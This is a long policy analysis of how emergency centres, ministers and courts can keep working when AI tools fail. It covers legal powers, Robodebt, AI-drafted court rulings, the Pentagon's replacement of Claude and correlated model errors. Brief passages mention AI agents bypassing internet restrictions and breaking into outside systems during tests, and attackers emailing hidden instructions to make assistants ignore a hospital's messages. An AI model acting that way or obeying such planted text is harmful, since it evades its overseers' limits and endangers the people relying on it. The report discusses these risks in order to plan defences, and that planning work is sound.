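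Crisis teams also change quickly. If 500 repair engineers arrive from other regions by noon and every pair needs its own secret, the centre must arrange 124,750 secrets. Supporters of managed reliance are right that people cannot do this by hand. But the centre can share one secret with each engineer, which cuts the number to 500, or issue signing devices and let software check the signatures. Either approach can be automated without AI.

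There is still disagreement about how the centre should treat people it has never met, such as a hospital manager reporting a failed generator. AI screening may be a reasonable first filter for their messages, provided that the centre calls back about flagged messages instead of discarding them. The centre can check a report against other sources before acting on it, but it may not be able to undo a false order. Anyone who can issue binding orders should therefore have a card before the emergency, and anyone who gains that power during the emergency should receive a card in person from someone who already has one.

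## Legal decisions: what an accountable official must decide

When the energy minister's aeroplane lands at 8.15, she calls the operations centre, gives the right letters from her code table and orders it to disconnect the third region. The staff know the order is genuine, but the grid company's lawyer asks which law allows it, because the company will have to answer to every hospital and factory it cuts off.

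The minister can answer him properly only after four tasks.

1. Finding the power: somebody identifies the law under which she can give the order.
2. Establishing the conditions: she satisfies herself that the facts the law demands really exist.
3. Exercising discretion: she chooses whether to use the power, on which region and for how long.
4. Giving reasons: she records why, so that courts, parliament and the people affected can challenge her.

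### The power and its conditions

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make emergency regulations, temporary rules that can do almost anything an act of Parliament could. Normally the King makes them on ministers' advice, but if arranging for him to do so would cause serious delay, a senior minister, such as the prime minister or a secretary of state, can make them instead. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", that the rules are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent. The regulations must open with a declaration that their effect is in "due proportion" to the emergency and that they respect human rights law.

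Under the U.S. federal regulation *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (eCFR, 2018), the president must first identify a grid security emergency in writing. The energy secretary may then order grid companies to take the measures "necessary in the judgment of the Secretary" to protect or restore critical parts of the grid. An order lasts at most 15 days, and renewing it requires a new written finding by the president.

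Congress defined this kind of emergency by its cause. The U.S. Code's *Critical electric infrastructure security* requires the occurrence or imminent danger of a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm, or a direct physical attack. Suppose the centre's AI assistant reports a cyberattack when a faulty software update caused the blackout. The same two regions would be without power in either case, but an American secretary could use this power only if an attack had occurred or was imminent. The difference would matter to companies because the regulations protect those that break certain other electricity rules to obey an emergency order.

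British ministers face less of this difficulty because their legal definition of an emergency covers events that threaten serious damage by disrupting energy supplies, whatever the cause. Legislators who want their emergency powers to work without AI could follow that example. An official can confirm by telephone that a region has no electricity, but working out who caused the outage may take weeks.

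Some powers unavoidably depend on facts that are hard to establish. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the president can use emergency economic powers, such as freezing foreign assets, only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. If an AI summary attributes an attack to a foreign group, that attribution may become the factual basis for using these powers. AI can gather the evidence, but the president needs to see it and how uncertain it is.

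The same title also requires the president, after declaring a national emergency, to specify the provisions of law under which officials will act. Until then, officials cannot use the statutory powers reserved for emergencies. If a drafting tool invented a section number and nobody noticed, officials could lack authority until the president named a real one.

People can stretch a power deliberately too. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how President Trump directed the Energy Department to use powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring ageing coal plants. Better legal research would not settle whether retiring a coal plant creates an emergency, because people disagree about what the word should cover, but voters and judges at least know who made the decision.

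### What software may decide by itself

Since 1 January 2017, Ludwigs and Velling note, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue some binding decisions in individual cases without any human involvement. Under the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion about what to do nor a margin of judgement about whether the legal requirements are met.

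Bills for the public broadcasting fee meet the test, and *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern) reproduces a provision that lets broadcasters issue them automatically on those terms. *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024) reports that most German states have adopted the section 35a rule. Tax and social security offices follow a looser rule that allows full automation unless an official has reason to examine the individual case.

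The German test produces sensible results in an emergency. An order to disconnect the third region fails it, because the minister could choose another region or ask factories to stop work. A fixed payment to every household in an evacuated town could pass. If 200,000 households qualify and an official needs five minutes for each, 100 officials working eight hours a day would take about 21 working days to approve the payments. Software could do it overnight. A government that insisted on human approval would leave families without money while they waited for officials who had no decision to make.

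However, the test covers only fully automated decisions. If AI picks the region and writes the order, and an official approves it with a click, the decision is probably outside section 35a, even if she has added nothing to it.

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that help people decide as well as those that decide alone. Its list of high-risk uses (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) includes dispatch software and AI that classifies emergency calls or triages emergency patients. Providers must design such systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system.

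These duties do not apply yet. In 2026, EU legislators postponed them from 2 August that year to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Some systems already in use before the new date have longer, but the final deadline for those intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

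The 2026 changes also affect the people who operate these systems. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires organisations to take steps to develop their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Even when the oversight duties apply, they will not make emergency dispatch independent of AI. A dispatcher who suspects that the software is ranking calls wrongly will be able to stop it. But to help the callers still waiting, she will need to have practised sorting calls herself and have a printed set of questions to ask.

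### Robodebt and the facts behind a decision

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme nicknamed Robodebt demanded that welfare recipients repay money that many of them did not owe. Unemployed people had reported their earnings every fortnight, and the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. Officials had previously asked employers for details when the two did not match. Robodebt's software instead spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the result as the person's fortnightly earnings.

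A simplified example shows the problem with averaging income. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, when she earns nothing. The software averages her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$500 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. She gets a demand for A$2,600, although she reported everything correctly, and has to find old payslips to disprove it.

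In November 2019 the government accepted a Federal Court order in a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. The court declared that the decision-maker had no material that could support the conclusion that she owed the debt. In 2021 a judge put the total unlawfully claimed at about A$1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful.

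Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no AI, so it is weak evidence of how accurate modern systems are. But a rule that only people may exercise discretion would not have stopped the scheme, because working out an overpayment involves little discretion. The software failed at the second of the minister's four tasks, because an annual total cannot establish what somebody earned in a given fortnight. Under the EU's AI Act, AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits would be classed as high-risk, but a formula that people wrote by hand may not count as AI.

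A crisis could produce the same mistake. Suppose a law lets the minister requisition fuel from any company holding more than a week's supply, and software estimates each company's stock from last year's average deliveries. Some companies on the resulting list will have empty tanks. An official who checks only that the software followed the formula will approve the list, but phoning five of the companies may reveal the problem.

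### Two court orders that nobody checked

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found errors that came from AI tools. In New Jersey, a 30 June opinion in a securities case contained quotations that the defendants said they had never made and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, according to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley (2025). In Mississippi, a 20 July order paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the defendants' motion, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

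Both judges explained themselves to the courts' administrative office. In New Jersey, Judge Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. He had banned such use, but only by word of mouth. In Mississippi, Judge Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public documents in the case. Both chambers normally reviewed drafts at several levels, and each judge said his released ruling was an early draft that had skipped all of them. Neither judge explained who had published the ruling or whether he had read it first.

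In both cases a review procedure existed, but nothing prevented a draft from going out without it. Opposing lawyers did the checking afterwards, and in the New Jersey case they wrote to the court 22 days after the opinion. A grid company that receives a disconnection order at 8.30 does not have that long. American companies can ask the energy secretary to reconsider a grid order, and the secretary may suspend it in the meantime, but a company that obeys at once may cut off the wrong region before anyone reads the objection.

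Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print and attach each cited case. The legal news site Above the Law called the printing wasteful, comparing it to going back to reference books after online research arrived. That criticism is fair for an ordinary court, but printing has an extra advantage for an emergency order, because staff must find a case before they can print it, and the paper remains readable in a blackout.

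Both judges also mentioned that their citation-checking software contains AI, although their clerks verify its results. Neals called AI functions in common research tools unavoidable. If so, a government lawyer may believe she is researching without AI when she is not, and would find out only when the service went down.

### Whether speed justifies more

Delay also causes deaths. If the third region could drag down the rest of the grid at 9.00, a lawyer who finds the right statute at 10.00 is too late to help. An AI tool might find the statute and its conditions and draft an order within a minute. Anyone who insists on slower methods for the sake of accountability should be able to say how many people may die as a result.

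Much of the delay, though, lies outside the search. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the British government's own figures for Consult, an AI tool for analysing public consultations. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, which was still far faster than reading everything by hand. A minister who receives an AI-written order in one minute still needs a lawyer to read the statute it cites and has to decide whether blacking out a region is proportionate.

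The official must also answer for that decision. Grassley made the same point about courts in a speech quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*: "The Senate confirms federal ...". According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), interim guidance for the US courts warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI and says users are accountable for work they do with it. The guidance also recommends extreme caution on novel legal questions, which emergencies often raise.

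Ministers have always signed orders on the advice of lawyers whose work they could not check, so a minister's signature alone proves little about her understanding. But she can ask a lawyer how sure he is and what would change his mind, and he can lose his job for inventing a case. She can put the same questions to a chatbot, but it faces no such penalty and may produce a fluent defense of an invented case.

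Legislators can reduce the harm from delay by letting ministers act before legal research is finished. Under the British Act, new regulations can count as necessary if officials cannot find out whether existing law would do without risking serious delay. Fast AI research could narrow this allowance, since a court might ask why nobody ran a quick search. Courts would be wise to accept that officials had reason to distrust the tool, at least when the emergency involves an attack on government computers.

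Governments can also do most of the legal work before a crisis, and AI is very useful for this. Stokel-Walker reports that New Zealand's legislative drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill, and that Italy's Senate uses it to group similar amendments. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found errors in legislation that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. An emergency ministry could have AI search its draft orders for similar errors months before it needs them.

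Drafters still have to check the results. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, commenting on US plans to use Google's Gemini to write regulations, warned that judges can strike down a rule if officials skip the required procedures. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, worries that if governments make AI central to their decisions, an outage, a sudden change to a model or pressure from a supplier could alter them. If lawyers finish and print a draft order in advance, none of these problems can affect it on the day it is needed.

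Suppose an AI tool takes two minutes to find a legal power and draft an order, and a lawyer takes 20 minutes to check both. Without AI, a lawyer might need two hours to do this from scratch, but only 15 minutes to complete an order that colleagues prepared last year. Prepared orders are therefore about as fast as AI for emergencies that planners foresaw. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, AI could save more than an hour and a half, and a minister with good reason to trust it would be right to use it.

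### The legal folder and the lawyer

The case for the final-decision view is strongest here, because legislators have already named the official who must be satisfied that the legal conditions are met. But the law does not ensure that she will have the statute, the facts or competent advice when the computers fail. The minimum a government should keep to provide these is small.

| Task | What AI may do when it works | What must be available without AI |
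|---|---|---|
| Finding the power | Search the law, provided that a lawyer opens every provision it cites | A printed sheet for each power, with its holder, conditions and time limit |
| Establishing the conditions | Gather evidence and show where each item came from | Telephone reports and instrument readings, with names and times |
| Exercising discretion | Suggest options, and take fixed-rule decisions where the law permits | The official, her deputies and a printed list of less drastic measures |
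| Giving reasons | Tidy the official's own reasons and look for contradictions | Pre-drafted orders with blanks for the facts and the reasons |

The blanks for reasons need care. In a 2020 order during Hurricane Laura, made under a different emergency power over electricity, the US energy secretary wrote "It is my judgment that" the order would meet the emergency, and said it would ease electricity shortages and protect life and health. An AI system could produce that sentence for any order. Before anyone drafts the full version, the minister could write two or three lines by hand, naming the facts she relied on and the main alternative she rejected. If a court later examines the order, it will have her actual reasons rather than better ones that software supplied afterwards.

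The centre also needs a lawyer who can use the folder. She has to notice when a pre-drafted order does not fit, for example because it covers only public companies and a private one owns the failing line, and tell the minister. At least one such lawyer and a deputy should be on call at all times, and the lawyer should keep a printed copy of the main emergency statutes at home. Twice a year, the centre could give her an unfamiliar scenario without a computer and time how long she takes to reach a sound answer. It could also give her an AI-drafted order containing one invented provision and see whether she finds it.

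Printed law goes out of date. A sheet that gave the correct starting date for the EU's rules on emergency dispatch software in June 2026 was wrong by the end of July. A lawyer should check the folder whenever the law changes and at least every six months, and sign and date each sheet so that a minister reading it in a blackout can see how old it is.

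## Whether a second AI system is an adequate backup

A ministry that relies on code tables, telephone lists and a legal folder must keep updating and practising with them. It could skip much of that work if a second AI system, from another company, took over whenever the first failed. Supporters of managed reliance see this as the natural backup, and in June 2026 the United States adopted a version of it for its armed forces and intelligence agencies.

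### What the American policy requires

President Trump signed the policy on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave national security agencies these orders, among others:

- Section 2(b): adapt commercial or open-source AI from diverse suppliers, large and small.
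- Section 2(c): ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Section 3(b): as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.
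- Section 4(a): within 120 days, change buying procedures so that agencies can quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors.

In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, supports the memorandum's effort to manage dependence on technology that the government did not design and cannot replicate. But he thinks Trump left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what the government may do with a company's model, and he would give Congress that power. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also worked on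 the aircraft experiments, asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology. He also doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the memorandum's language on accountability.

Others object to the haste. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

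A contract binds only the supplier, so it cannot stop an enemy from disabling a system. Sections 3(b) and 4(a) of Trump's memorandum are also in tension, because agencies must bring in the best suppliers and drop any that keeps insisting on its own limits. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but none of its public instructions uses the term. None requires an agency to be able to work without AI either, though a classified annex may.

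### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The policy grew out of a dispute over Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits on the Pentagon's use of the model and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon was using the model.

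Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

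Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned in an internal memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a negotiation that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander under fire would have good reason to reject that arrangement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

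On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products at once, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal status that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove the products within 180 days.

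Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury's staff had lost access by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Planners need this information before they lose a system.

The Pentagon took longer than planned. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the Maven targeting system had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources contradicted him, saying that in late September the department was still using Claude for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and describing Claude as part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic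 AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, the department announced that it had stopped using Claude. Lauren Kahn, Horowitz's co-researcher and a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

The 220 days probably overstate how long an emergency switch would take, because the Pentagon was allowed to keep using Claude. Engineers who had lost it overnight would have worked faster. But the hypothetical operations centre can go only two hours without a reliable summary, so a supplier whose model is not yet installed there cannot serve as its backup, even with a signed contract.

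Michael called relying on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either. He is a party to the dispute, but his remarks suggest that another company's model can take over the work. On 31 August the Pentagon also added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

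### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic was not an adversary.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law requires no bad motive and that Hegseth's judgement only had to be reasonable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at an agency. Lin had looked at what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control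 and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude and had worked with Anthropic to fix the problem.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The Washington majority still saw a risk because a company's training can limit what a model will do later, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports. Any AI developer's training can limit its models in this way.

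On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing. In the meantime, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

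The ban in Trump's memorandum on disabling systems would not have helped the civilian agencies in February. They lost Claude because the president told them to stop using it, not because their supplier switched it off. Only a second model that was already working could have replaced it.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Two working systems are much safer than one if they fail for different reasons. Engineers often estimate the benefit with a simple formula:

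P(both fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)²

Here p is the chance that one system is unusable when the centre needs it, and β (beta) is the share of its failures whose cause also disables the other system. The first term, βp, is the chance of a shared failure. Each system fails independently with probability (1−β)p, and the chance that both do so at once is that number squared.

Suppose each AI assistant is unusable in 2% of emergencies.

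| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both fail | Double failures in 10,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 4 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.23% | 23 |
| 50% | 1.01% | 101 |
| 100% | 2% | 200 |

If each AI assistant fails 2% of the time and the two share no causes of failure, adding a second cuts the risk of having no working assistant fiftyfold. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, it cuts the risk only about ninefold, and about 20 of every 23 double failures come from the shared cause. A third assistant with the same weakness would prevent only about three of those 23. Once a centre has two suppliers, spending money on removing their shared weaknesses will usually do more good than spending it on a third supplier.

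β, the share of an assistant's failures that come from a cause shared with the other assistant, is hard to estimate because double failures are rare and most of those that agencies have counted happened on ordinary days. An attack on the electricity grid would probably raise both β and p, the chance that a given assistant fails. If p rose to 20% and β to 50%, both assistants would fail in 11% of such emergencies.

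### Outages and withdrawals

Companies can depend on the same infrastructure without their customers noticing, as several recent outages have shown. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. The two come from rival companies, and nothing was wrong with the models themselves. An agency that used one as a backup for the other, and reached both through the public internet, could have lost both at once.

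A month earlier, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia had interrupted banks, messaging apps and some government websites. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Many needed manual repair, and a second AI system is no use to a dispatcher whose computer will not start.

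A planner can find many of the dependencies two assistants share by tracing each one's route to the duty officer's screen and checking whether both use the same cloud region, login service, network provider or power supply. Jackson's warning about many firms' tools running in one data centre also applies.

Developers also suspend their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a Press Trust of India report, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a model, and tool use means letting it operate other software, as an assistant does when it collects emails and sensor readings. Press reports described the announcement as a pause in training, and it is unclear whether any government user lost a service. If a developer stopped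 tool use for its customers, an operations centre's assistant could lose access to its messages within minutes, for reasons unrelated to the centre.

A second supplier is a good answer to this risk, and so is a copy of a model on the government's own computers, which a developer cannot withdraw remotely. Lin's findings show that a company can supply even an advanced commercial model this way. The copy would gradually fall behind newer models, but if it could still translate and summarise, it would be a reasonable fallback.

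### Whether different models make different mistakes

When a system is running but wrong, a second one helps only if it gives a different answer. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

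Knight and Leveson ran each student's version of the program on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases two or more versions failed on the same input, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem. Most inputs that caused a failure affected only one version, so a second version was still worth having, but it helped much less than multiplying the failure rates had suggested.

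Language models have much in common because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other set, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

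This 60% counts only cases in which both models are already wrong, so it is not the β in the formula. It indicates how often an officer comparing their answers in those cases would find that they match. Suppose two assistants classify each substation as live, dark, partly working or unknown. If their errors were random, they would disagree on about 67 of every 100 substations that both got wrong, which would alert the officer. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, they would disagree on about 40. On the other 60, both would give the same wrong answer, which would look to her like confirmation.

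Buying from different companies did surprisingly little to reduce shared errors. Among the 71 models, two from the same company agreed on their errors about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A government that buys the two best models may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

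When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. An agency that uses one AI system to check another's summaries should expect the checker to miss errors it would have made itself, and should test the checker against reports that people have verified.

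Their hiring simulation resembles the problem of the nurse's discarded message. Each of up to 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, well under 1% of applicants would have received no interview, but about 20% received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so the overlap may not all be error. Still, if several AI filters read the operations centre's 4,000 messages and one discards a message, the others are likely to rate it unimportant too.

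Kim and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings. Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. None of these studies tested models on a live emergency, and developers have since released better models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the link between accuracy and similar mistakes gives no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to differ more between models.

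### When somebody is attacking

An attacker who has taken over one supplier's system may not control the other's. The second assistant then helps, because its summary will start to differ from the first one's. The duty officer will know that something is wrong, but not which summary is correct. A third model could break the tie, unless it shares a mistake with the compromised one. A phone call to the substation would be a more reliable check.

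Attackers can also target what the assistants share, such as the grid company's data. They might email the centre hidden instructions, written to work on any language model, to ignore messages from a particular hospital. Or they might steal the password of the administrator who manages both systems. The formula does not account for such attacks, because β measures how often shared causes of failure arise by accident, and attackers look for them deliberately.

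Another reason for caution is that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their own AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

### Which failures a second model covers

| What goes wrong | Does a second company's model help? | What the centre also needs |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier's service goes down | Yes | A separate cloud, login and network route |
| A developer suspends its model, or the government bans it | Yes | The second model already installed and tested |
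| One model refuses a lawful task | Usually | Tests of both models on the same tasks |
| One model makes an unusual mistake | Often | Someone who compares the two and can check the facts |
| Both models misread a new kind of event | No | First-hand reports from people on the scene |
| Both models receive false data | No | A source that bypasses the data feed |
| The centre loses power or its network | No | Radios, telephones and paper |
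| An attacker controls the centre's own computers | No | Equipment that never connects to them |

Managed reliance is therefore a sound policy for when a supplier fails, which may well be the most common problem. A second model can restore nearly full service, which a small staff working by telephone cannot. An agency whose work can tolerate an occasional false summary may need only two suppliers and a tested way of switching between them.

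A second AI system protects poorly against the failures in the lower half of the table, and a serious attack could cause several of them at once. To handle those failures, the centre needs people who can work without either model, and the cost of training and paying them should be compared with the price of a second contract.

A crisis centre can test how well a second AI assistant protects it against an outage by switching off the main one without warning and timing how long the second takes to produce a usable summary. When staff plant false entries in exercises, they should put them in data that both assistants read, because comparing the two summaries will not reveal errors in shared data.

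## The cost of keeping people able to work without AI

Before an emergency starts, a centre must already be paying people who can work without AI, and their salaries are the largest cost. The staff also need time to practise, up-to-date printed records, and equipment such as radios and satellite phones. A government also loses some benefit whenever people do by hand something that AI does better, though this loss appears in no budget.

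### A budget for ten posts

Staffing a post day and night takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee is on duty for about 1,750 of them after weekends, holidays, illness and training. If the operations centre staffs ten such posts and each person costs $150,000 a year, including pension and office space, the 50 people would cost $7.5 million a year.

Suppose also that the chance of a crisis without usable AI is 2% a year, or about one every 50 years. The team pays for itself if the loss it averts in that crisis is greater than:

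yearly cost ÷ yearly chance = $7.5 million ÷ 0.02 = $375 million

In recent years the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. By that measure the team would have to save 29 lives in the crisis.

All the inputs are invented, and the answer moves a long way when they change.

| What changes | Yearly cost | Loss the team must avert in the crisis |
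|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $7.5 million | $375 million |
| The yearly chance is 0.5% | $7.5 million | $1.5 billion |
| The yearly chance is 5% | $7.5 million | $150 million |
| Each person costs $200,000 | $10 million | $500 million |
| The centre keeps four posts | $3 million | $150 million |
| Staff spend half their time on other useful work | $3.75 million | $188 million |

The team must prevent $375 million in losses to pay for itself. If it can prevent only a tenth of the damage, that requires a crisis that would otherwise cost at least $3.75 billion.

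The yearly chance is the hardest number to estimate, since experts' forecasts of AI crises differ widely. Planners can avoid much of the argument by first estimating the loss the team would avert in a crisis, then working out how likely a crisis must be to justify keeping the team. If they think it would avert $1 billion, it is worth having whenever the chance is above 0.75% a year, or about one crisis in 130 years. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above that threshold.

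Records and equipment barely affect the result. If printing, radios and a part-time clerk to keep the lists current cost $250,000 a year, the team has to avert another $12.5 million in losses to justify them. The result depends mainly on salaries, so supporters of managed reliance would rather pay a second AI supplier, which is a much cheaper backup for the failures it covers.

### Paying for a reduced service

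The centre may need far fewer than ten posts, because people do not have to handle as many reports as the AI. Suppose the assistant sorts 5,000 reports a day and an analyst can read 200. Replacing the assistant completely takes 25 analysts a day, but reading only the most urgent fifth takes five. Keeping 25 analysts on duty every day of the year means employing about 42 people, at a cost of $6.3 million. Keeping five on duty means employing about nine, at a cost of $1.35 million.

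Suppose the full service would avert $400 million of loss in a crisis and the reduced service $300 million, because the urgent reports matter most. If the chance of a crisis is 2% a year, both are worth paying for. But the full service's 33 extra people cost about $5 million a year and avert only another $2 million of loss a year on average, so that money would probably do more good elsewhere.

Under the reduced service, staff would have to decide which reports are urgent, which the AI used to do. Skimming all 5,000 for ten seconds each would take 14 hours, the work of nearly two more people. The centre could avoid this by giving hospitals and pumping stations a separate emergency number and address in advance, and telling them to start each message with the hours of power or water they have left. It would still miss warnings from anyone without these contact details, and planners should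 say so when they write down the standard they accept.

### Whether skills fade

The budget assumes that the people the centre pays can still do the work. The most discussed recent evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths and ran it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

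In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without the software, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

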